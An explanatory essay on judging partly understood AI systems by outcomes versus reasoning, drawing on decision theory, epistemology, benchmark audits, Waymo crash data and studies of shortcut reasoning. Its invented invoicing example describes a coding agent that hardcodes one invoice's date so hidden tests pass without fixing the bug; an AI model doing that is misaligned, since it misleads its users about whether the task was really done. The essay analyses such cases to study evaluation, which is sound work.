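# Right Answers for Wrong Reasons and Wrong Answers for Right Reasons: Explaining the Outcomes of Partly Understood AI Systems

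## Outcomes, reasons and luck

An outcome is what happened when an AI system acted in a particular case, such as whether it answered correctly, completed a task or caused harm. Explaining an outcome means saying why it happened, and an attribution is the claim that a particular cause produced it. Attributions are easy to get wrong when nobody fully understands the system, because a bad method can produce a good result and a good method can fail. An engineer may then credit the system with a skill it lacks or repair a part that worked.

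The distinction between a decision and its result is much older than computing. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the theologian Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people fail to tell fortune from wisdom. It also quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, so that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. In poker, the correct play is the one most likely to win, and *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (National Academies, 2026) observes that it often loses the hand. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people rate the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out.

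### Four combinations of process and outcome

In an invented case, an online shop's invoicing program crashes on every order placed in December because it calculates the month payment is due by adding one to the current month, which gives 13. The shop gives a coding agent the bug report, which quotes one failed invoice. The agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. It submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the changed code passes tests that the agent cannot see.

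| | The tests pass | The tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process:** the agent finds the faulty addition and makes December roll over into January | Earned success: every December order now gets a correct due date | Unlucky failure: one test demands a log message that the bug report never mentioned |
| **Unsound process:** the agent writes in the right date for the one invoice in the report | Lucky success: the tests try only that invoice | Earned failure: the tests try a second December order and the program crashes |

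A process is sound if it would usually succeed in similar cases. A lucky success is a good outcome from a process that would often fail in such cases, and an unlucky failure is a bad outcome from a sound process. The statistician Mark Otto draws the same table in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026) and considers lucky success the most harmful of the four combinations of process and outcome, because the reward comes before anyone notices the flaw.

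Coding agents often succeed by luck. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, grades patches by running tests that the projects' developers wrote. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had already passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. One problem, from the web framework Django, required passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches didn't convert the password to text, but they passed because the original test used only a password that was already text. They would have failed on a password stored as a number.

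The same benchmark also provides evidence of unlucky failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that a sample picked for its failures cannot give the rate for the whole benchmark. The sample does give a minimum, however. Since 59.4 percent of 27.6 percent is about 16 percent, at least that share of all the problems have such tests.

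Making tests stricter so that they catch more wrong patches tends to make them reject more correct ones. Yu and colleagues inspected their own stricter tests before the main count and found 53 problems where the added tests depended on details of the reference solution, so they revised or removed them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured the trade-off on tests that agents write for themselves. The setup with the best score for catching wrong patches, 88.57 percent, accepted only 50.20 percent of the correct ones. A recorded pass or fail can therefore be wrong in either direction, even before we consider outside luck, such as a payment provider changing its date format on the night the shop installs a good patch.

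Outcomes can still be evidence about a process, and Baron and Hershey allow two legitimate uses of them. A reviewer who does not know what the decision maker knew may reasonably suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision, and anyone can learn the real odds from a run of similar cases. But a single outcome cannot improve a reviewer's judgment of a decision whose odds the reviewer already knows. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, applies this point to language models and argues that scoring a model's decisions by their results is defensible only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Helzner instead proposes checking whether a model's choices respond to probabilities and stakes as a stated theory of rational choice requires.

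### Three senses of "wrong reason"

The phrase "right for the wrong reason" covers three different faults, and a system can have one without the others.

The first is an invalid argument, in which the answer is correct but the steps written out before it contain an error or do not lead to it. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three small models and found flaws behind 50 to 69 percent of the correct answers, depending on the model. Orderly steps can also lead to a wrong answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models' answers to one medical question. Both explanations are fluent and similar in form, but they differ on one anatomical fact, which makes one answer wrong. The model that has the fact wrong will probably fail whenever a question depends on it, so its error should not be put down to bad luck, even though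 its reasoning looks sound.

A reason can also be wrong because the outcome had a different cause from the one people assumed. Suppose the invoicing agent produces the correct patch, with a careful diagnosis attached, because the shop's code is public and the repaired version was in the model's training data. The diagnosis is valid and the patch works everywhere, but the owner is still mistaken to conclude that the agent can diagnose bugs. OpenAI's other complaint about SWE-bench Verified was that models had been trained on the solutions. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports a simpler case, in which older models sometimes gave the correct verdict on a true-or-false question before writing out their reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have produced the verdict.

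The last sense is a method that works only in the cases tried. The Django patches belong here, as does any system that relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the tested cases but doesn't make it right. This sense is closest to lucky success because it directly concerns what would happen in other cases. The other two are at most grounds for suspecting that a method would fail elsewhere, since a model may write a muddled argument and still have a dependable method.

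### True by luck

Philosophers met this problem when they tried to define knowledge. On a familiar definition, knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if it is true and they believe it on good grounds. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that this is not enough. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but he did not know it, because he relied on the coins in Jones's pocket and the belief was true because of the coins in his own.

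The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes an early example of this kind from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, written around 770. Travellers walk towards a mirage and find real water there, under a rock.

One later repair adds a condition called safety, which says that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains it with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone looks at a clock at noon and correctly concludes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Had they looked a few minutes earlier or later, the same method would have given them a false belief, so their true belief was unsafe. Defenders disagree about how strict the condition should be. Timothy Williamson allows no errors in cases close to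 the actual one, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few if none is in a very close case.

They also deny that "easily" means "probably". A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but on Pritchard's account its holder cannot know this in advance, because very little would have to change for the ticket to win. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) objects that appealing to close possibilities here has no advantage over appealing to probabilities. The probabilistic reading is at least easier to use for judging machines, since an engineer can run an agent on a hundred similar bugs and count the failures.

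Either reading leaves open which cases count as similar, and whether a success counts as luck often depends on that. If every Django site stored its password as text, the 25 patches would never fail in use. In a well-known example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry, whose eyesight is good, drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. His way of recognising barns, which is reliable at home, is unreliable in that county because of the fakes. Likewise, an agent that trusts whatever diagnosis a bug report contains may do well in a carefully run project and badly in a careless one.

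### What needs explaining, and why AI makes it hard

"Why did it do that?" can be a question about a single answer, a pattern of behaviour or the result of a whole deployment. The shop's owner might ask why the agent wrote a date into the code on Tuesday, while the agent's developer is more likely to ask why it does this in one task out of ten. If wrong invoices go out for a week, the shop's customers will want to know how that could happen, and the explanation will include the tests, the person who approved the patch and the lack of any check on outgoing invoices. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. Philosophers similarly distinguish claims about a particular event from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer", which can be true without establishing what caused one patient's illness.

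Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same request can produce a sound patch on one attempt and an unsound one on the next. Repeating the request helps, but a model can give the same wrong answer each time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 economics tasks in five rounds. Adding a misleading passage to the task cut the share of correct answers from 62.2 to 49.1 percent, but the explanations stayed as fluent as before.

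An AI system's behavior also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. Developers can change the model or the harness without changing the other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of a coding benchmark, tested two models, each in its own maker's harness and again in a common one. A language model then read every failed run and attributed the failure to either the tested model or the task. It had no option for the harness, so it would have misclassified any failure that began there.

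Asking a system to explain its behaviour is unreliable, because its explanation is another output and may be mistaken. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, instead tested models with questions about everyday situations. Some correct answers were reached for the wrong reasons, and some glaring mistakes came from applying the wrong picture of the situation, often in much the same way that people do.

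### Counterfactuals

Most attributions rest on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "If the bug report had quoted no invoice, the agent would not have written in a date." If that is true, the quoted invoice was a cause of the bad patch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and its modern form to David Lewis in 1973. Lewis's test is to imagine that the supposed cause is missing, keep the course of events as close as possible to the real one, and ask whether the effect would be missing too.

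The test can miss a real cause. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees this and holds back. The first shot caused the death, but without it the second assassin would have killed him. Similarly, an agent may copy a fix from a hint in its instructions when it would otherwise have reproduced the same fix from its training data. Deleting the hint wouldn't change the fix, even though the fix came from the hint. Lewis handled the assassin case by tracing the chain of events from cause to effect, which is harder to do inside a large model.

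Chance is the other complication. In one example, a bomb goes off if a Geiger counter clicks often enough within ten minutes, and a dial sets how many clicks it takes. Someone turns the dial to make an explosion more likely, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded at the old setting. Lewis therefore counted something as a cause when the effect would have been much less likely without it. If a model's outputs vary, one rerun without the quoted invoice shows little about whether the invoice caused the bad patch. The investigator has to compare how often the patch appears with and without the invoice.

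### Five views

People who study or operate AI systems hold five broad views about how to explain the systems' outcomes. Some think a long record of a system's outcomes, counted over many cases, is enough to decide how far to rely on it, without knowing the reasons behind them. Others think a right answer deserves credit only if the reasoning behind it is also sound. In practice, they judge the text a model writes on the way to its answer and assess its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. A more sceptical group accepts only experiments that rerun the case with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. A fourth group looks for the cause in the model itself, either in its internal workings or in the training that gave it its habits. The fifth view comes from the study of industrial accidents and attributes an incident to the whole system,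 including the harness, the tests, the people in charge and their organisation.

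## The view that a long record of outcomes is enough

People who judge an AI system by its record think the most important thing to know is how often it succeeds. They accept that any single success may be luck. But good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so as cases accumulate, the share of successes settles near the system's true rate. If the coding agent from the invoicing example has fixed 290 of the last 300 bugs, the shop's owner has a good idea of what to expect from the next one, whatever method the agent uses. The owner would also find it much easier to count the bugs that came back than to check an explanation of the agent's behaviour, which might be wrong.

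### Reliable processes

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a similar idea about human belief in 1979. His process reliabilism counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains. Eyesight, memory and good reasoning qualify, but wishful thinking and guesswork do not. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. The believer need not be able to explain the process.

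Under reliabilism, a correct belief can be unjustified. Suppose Arthur has good evidence for a conclusion but accepts it only because he hopes it is true. Even if the conclusion is correct, his belief is unjustified because it came from wishful thinking, which is often wrong. Goldman added that a belief reached by inference also needs justified premises, much as an agent that trusts bug reports needs accurate ones.

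Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified, and BonJour thought it plainly was not. Goldman later replied that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles the ones they distrust. Someone who judges by records can reply more simply that Norman has never checked whether his hunches are correct. If he had written down a thousand of them and found them all correct, he would have a good reason to trust the next one.

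It is hard to say which process a record of outcomes belongs to. Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that a reliabilist theory has to identify the processes it relies on, but any belief comes from many processes at once. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of seeing a computer, which is a case of vision, of vision in good conditions, and of vision in good conditions at that exact place and time. These processes may have different success rates.

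The shop's owner has the same difficulty. Suppose the agent has succeeded on 900 of 1,000 bugs overall but on only 12 of the 20 that involved dates. The December bug belongs to both groups. It is more like the 20 date bugs, but so few cases give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, compared with about two points for all 1,000.

### Medicine without mechanisms

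Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, points out that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

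London concludes that when doctors know little about the underlying causes, they should choose a diagnostic system for its tested accuracy, even if nobody can explain its answers. A less accurate system leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests, and a general preference for simple models doesn't account for those harms. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this an argument from consistency, since it applies the same standards of evidence to AI models as to other medical interventions.

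The best-known case against this view is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowers their death rate. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct.

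London replies that the network was right about patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. He would restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on. This is a reasonable rule, but someone has to notice when the question has changed. In the pneumonia case, the problem was found by looking at how the network rated one group of patients, and could not be seen in its accuracy score.

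Another objection is that an accurate system may not help patients if doctors ignore or misread its answers, so a slightly less accurate system that they understand could do more good. London can largely accept this, because he also wants trials that compare a system with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients. Blackman reviewed the published arguments in 2025 and found a compelling case against autonomous black-box algorithms in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

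The comparison with drugs is weaker than it first seems. People usually trust a modern drug because of randomised trials, in which patients are assigned by chance to receive it or not. Patients who would have recovered anyway are spread across both groups, so the difference between the groups measures the drug's effect. A simple count of an AI system's successes has no comparison group. A developer can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same from year to year.

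### What one outcome shows, and what ten show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an outcome should change the owner's confidence in the agent's process. Suppose the owner initially thinks the process is sound with probability 0.7. Suppose also that a sound process fixes a bug with probability 0.9, and an unsound one with probability 0.6.

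The agent then tries to fix a bug, and the fix works. The probability that its process is sound and the fix works is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that its process is unsound and the fix works is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The probability that the process is sound is now 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.18), or about 0.78. If the fix had failed, the two figures would have been 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the probability would have fallen from 0.7 to about 0.37.

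| What the owner has seen | Probability that the process is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 |
| One success | 0.78 |
| One failure | 0.37 |
| Nine successes and one failure | 0.96 |
| Ten successes | 0.99 |

A failure counts for more than a success here because a sound process rarely fails, while an unsound one often succeeds. Each success multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by four, so it takes between three and four successes to offset one failure. Even so, after a single failure there is still a better than one-in-three chance that the process is sound, and an owner who scraps the agent at that point may well be scrapping a good one.

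This result depends on the two processes having different success rates. If the unsound process relies on a shortcut that works in 90 percent of the tested cases, it succeeds as often as the sound one, and the probability of soundness stays at 0.7 after ten successes or ten thousand. The record still shows how often the agent succeeds in cases like those, which may be all the owner needs unless the agent will also face cases in which the shortcut fails.

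### Upper limits and error bars

A system with no failures on its record may still fail sometimes. Under the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* independent trials without a failure, with 95 percent confidence. For 300 trials the limit is about 1 percent, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time has a probability of only about 0.05 (0.99^300) of getting through all 300, and systems with higher failure rates are even less likely to do so. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

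When a system fails some of the time, testers usually put error bars around its success rate. If *p* is the share of successes in *n* independent trials, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*, and a 95 percent error bar extends about two standard errors each way. For 90 successes in 100 trials, it runs from about 84 to 96 percent. For 900 successes in 1,000 trials, it narrows to about 88 to 92 percent.

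Rerunning the same cases narrows the margin of error less than adding the same number of new cases would. An engineer who runs an agent 20 times on each of 50 bugs has 1,000 results but only 50 bugs. If the agent always fixes 45 of them and never fixes the other five, the reruns add nothing to what the first run showed. The margin is about eight points either way, and treating the results as 1,000 separate cases would wrongly shrink it to two. The engineer can avoid this mistake by averaging the runs for each bug and calculating the margin from the spread of the 50 averages.

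### When luck swamps skill

In some activities, skill changes each outcome so little that even thousands of cases are too few to show it reliably. In poker, a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5 percent of the money wagered, because the competent player already avoids most of the expensive mistakes. Suppose a professional wins an average of 5 chips per hundred hands, with a standard deviation of 90 chips, meaning that the result of any hundred hands typically lands within about 90 chips of the average. The professional still has a nearly 30 percent chance of being behind after 10,000 hands, and about a 4 percent chance after 100,000.

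A year of profits may show little about the skill of an AI system that trades shares or picks companies to invest in. There will never be a record for a decision that nobody can repeat, such as a government's first response to a new technology. Judging by results works best when there are many similar cases and the quality of the process strongly affects each outcome.

### What the arithmetic assumes

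These calculations treat the cases as independent. If ten bugs all come from the same faulty line, fixing all ten is closer to one success than to ten, and the probability that the process is sound should be nearer 0.78 than 0.99. Failures can also cluster. If an agent misreads one date format, months can pass without an invoice in that format, and then several can arrive on the same day and the agent will get them all wrong.

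They also assume that the system stays the same. After an update to the model or its harness, the old record is evidence about the new system only to the extent that the new system behaves like the old one. A developer who updates an agent every month may never collect 30,000 trials of any one version.

The last assumption is that someone has marked the outcomes correctly, and error bars do not account for mistakes in marking. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, which gives the leading agent's original score a margin of error of about 3.6 points, but that score fell by 16.6 points under Yu and colleagues' stricter tests. Running the original tests on thousands of similar problems would have narrowed the margin without correcting the score.

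### False passes and false failures

False passes, such as the 25 Django patches, make a record of passes less informative. Suppose the shop's tests accept half of all wrong patches. The sound process now passes 95 percent of the time instead of 90, and the unsound process passes 80 percent of the time instead of 60. Ten passes in a row raise the probability of soundness to 0.93, whereas ten real successes would have raised it to 0.99.

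False failures make each failure less informative. If the tests accept no wrong patches but reject one correct patch in ten, a single failure lowers the probability of soundness from 0.70 to 0.49. Without false failures, it would fall to 0.37. Audits like OpenAI's tend to find false failures and miss false passes because auditors usually check only failed cases.

Marking can go wrong even on a multiple-choice test, where a program only has to work out which option the model chose. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic marking with human judgment for eight small models. The simplest program searches the reply for a phrase such as "The answer is B". It agreed with the human markers 97.9 percent of the time when the prompt required a fixed answer format, but only 84.3 percent when the prompt asked the models to reason first. Such methods often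 underestimated the models. Programs that used a language model to find the answer agreed with the human markers on about 90 percent of the reasoned replies, but made systematic errors of their own.

Requiring a fixed format would make marking easier, but Molfese and colleagues found that it can make the models perform worse, because they tend to do better when they can reason freely before answering. A tester may therefore have to choose between measuring a weaker performance accurately and a stronger one with more marking errors.

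### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the best current case for judging an AI system by its results. The outcomes matter in themselves, the cars have driven a great many miles, and human drivers provide a comparison group. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

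The comparison uses police records of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

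Rates matter more than totals for a growing fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in three cities. The rule of three works for miles as well as for trials, so it gives an upper limit on the true rate of such crashes in each city.

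| City | Miles driven (millions) | Upper limit on Waymo's serious-injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than people do. In Austin the margin is small. In Atlanta the record cannot rule out a rate higher than the human one, even though Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction there. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about them.

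In *Rise of the machines*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when the federal government required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contacts. People report far less, and about half of all crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To make the two sets of records comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or possibly in only 22 percent of cases.

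The result depends on which crashes the researchers count. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 372 of the reported crashes over about 50 million miles, or roughly 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.1 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers. After the researchers removed the minor incidents, 64 crashes remained, or 1.3 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Their judgments about which incidents were minor were subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They still had to take the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

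The same study shows how misleading a short record can be. Waymo's measured crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city and reported an injury crash rate there 84 percent below the human rate.

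A lower crash rate does not by itself show what makes the cars safer. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 percent, and airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat than a sober and attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues consider this average a legitimate baseline but add that beating it does not make a robotaxi safe.

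The assumption that the system stays the same fits Waymo less well. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warning that the company's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by a different system from the one on the road today. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. A 2017 study of the same project, then at Google, found a crash rate 64 percent below the human one, so the results have at least been fairly steady.

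On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The 82 percent figure has little bearing on that decision because the comparison leaves out freeways. Even if the incidents had happened on city streets, the figure would not have included them, because it counts only crashes and nobody crashed.

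Waymo also relies on more than its record. Before it releases new software, it tests the software against set criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It then uses the crash record to check whether those judgments were right.

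## The view that the reasoning must be judged as well as the answer

If a shortcut succeeds as often as a sound method, reading the reasoning might tell them apart, but counting successes will not. Suppose the coding agent explains its December patch by writing that the invoice in the bug report should be due on 14 January, so the program will now return that date. Anyone who reads this can predict that the patch will fail on the next December order, while an owner who only counts passes won't find out until that order arrives.

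Mathematics teachers apply the same principle when they ask pupils to show their working. They give most of the marks to a pupil who uses the right method but slips in the last line, and few to one who writes down a correct answer with no valid working. People who judge AI systems this way think a right answer deserves full credit only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and a wrong answer may deserve some credit. Their method, called process evaluation, works only if the system writes out its reasoning, so it would not have helped with the pneumonia network, which produced only a risk rating.

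### How process evaluation works

An evaluator splits the model's stated reasoning into steps, often at line breaks or the ends of sentences. A grader scores each step, and the evaluator combines the scores into an overall score. The evaluator then uses that score and the correctness of the answer to sort each case into one of four combinations of sound or flawed reasoning with a right or wrong answer.

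*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* used a simple version of this method and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of correct answers. Three language models graded each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority grade was used. Reasoning counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. In the paper's example, a model calculates 15 percent of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gives the product as 12. The product is 16, but the two mistakes cancel, so the answer is right.

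Laksh Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed reasoning and raising false alarms. At this threshold, one wrong step out of four gives a score of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one wrong step out of five gives exactly 0.8, which does not, even if the whole answer depended on that step. The 50 to 69 percent figure therefore measures how often the text contained a good deal of error, and is only a rough guide to how often the models were lucky.

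The rate also varied with the task, from 44 percent for one model on school mathematics problems to 84 percent for another on questions that require combining facts from several articles. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand and found that calculation errors were the most common. Telling the models to criticise their own reasoning usually made it worse. All three models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the rates may not apply to those.

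### Shortcuts in frontier models

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied much stronger models on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They looked for correct answers that a model had reached by guessing, by trying numbers until one fitted, or by recalling a likely answer and checking only that it was consistent with the question. They counted a solution as a shortcut if one of these methods replaced the step the problem was meant to test and the rest of the reasoning did not independently establish the answer. Trying candidates was acceptable if the model tried every possible one.

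Between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of correct answers relied on shortcuts by this standard, depending on the model. Shortcuts were rare on common problems, at 2.2 percent, but rose to 28.3 percent on Olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Excluding these answers can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1 percent of the problems correctly and Kimi K3 answered 46.9 percent, but without the shortcut answers, Kimi K3 led by 41.7 to 38.0 percent.

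Some shortcuts in this sense are dependable rather than lucky. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model estimated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right, and the same search would work on similar problems.

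Ren and colleagues also told a model to avoid shortcuts and to decline to answer if it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, its share of correct answers fell from 50.6 to 37.3 percent. Correct answers that relied on shortcuts fell from 9.4 to 2.1 percent of the problems, and correct answers without them fell from 41.2 to 35.2 percent. The instruction therefore removed most of the correct answers that relied on shortcuts, but it also removed almost as many that did not.

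### Mismatches in both directions on ConceptARC

ConceptARC is a set of visual puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Finding the rule and applying it are separate tasks, so a solver can succeed at one and fail at the other.

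In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, one model attempted 160 of these puzzles three times each, and a second model judged the first model's understanding from its reasoning alone. In 38 percent of the 480 evaluations, either the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, or the answer was wrong but the understanding was sound. That figure combines the two cases, which call for opposite repairs.

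In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) judged answers and reasoning separately. They gave three models 480 ConceptARC tasks, each once as text, with numbers standing for colours, and once as an image. They asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. Human graders marked each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

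| | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (text) | Tasks with the intended rule (image) | Tasks with a correct grid (image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 27% | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 27% | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 19% | 14.4% | 6.9% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, accuracy overstated the models' ability. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to sort the least common colours by their code numbers and choose the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it could fail if the colours were renumbered. People who solved the same tasks gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 7 percent of their correct grids, although the graders could not classify the rules for another 19 percent.

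With images, accuracy understated how well the models found the intended rules. Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5 percent of the tasks but produced a correct grid on only 5.8 percent. It must therefore have combined the right rule with a wrong grid on at least 17.7 percent of all tasks, which is nearly a fifth of its failures. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so engineers who want better results should probably work on the models' vision before their reasoning.

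Testing a rule on ten grids makes it harder to pass by luck than testing it on one, so someone who prefers to judge by outcomes could argue that more grids would expose a bad rule without anyone having to read it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The most accurate model tested got 63.5 percent of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten on fewer than 24 percent of the tasks. These scores do not show why a model failed. A model that always finds the right rule but slips on 4 percent of grids would complete all ten on only about two thirds of tasks (0.96^10).

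### Wrong answers from sound reasoning

Engineering problems are useful for studying failures because a program can calculate every intermediate quantity as well as the final answer. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, wrote 150 problem templates and generated 15 versions of each with different numbers. They gave every version to 11 models, which produced 24,750 responses. For each response, they checked the final answer and counted how many of the reference solution's intermediate quantities it reached.

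Many wrong answers followed largely correct work. For the four least accurate models, wrong answers contained 46 to 59 percent of the milestones, while coincidence would account for at most 17.5 percent. Up to 25 percent of these models' wrong answers reached every milestone. Claude Sonnet 5 was right far more often, and most of its few wrong answers also reached every milestone. Engineers who read 137 wrong answers from four of the models attributed most of them to calculation slips.

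The five most accurate models gave 126 answers that the checker marked wrong, but 38 of them were nearly right, within 0.2 percent of the target. Those 38 were marked wrong because the question prescribed how many digits to give.

A model that reaches every milestone but still fails has not necessarily been unlucky. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved all 15 versions of 90 percent of the templates, so when it slips, the same approach will usually work next time. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, solved all 15 versions of only 31 percent. If a model often chooses the right calculation but does it wrongly, its failures are a predictable result of poor arithmetic. A teacher might still give it marks for method, but someone who has to rely on the answer should not.

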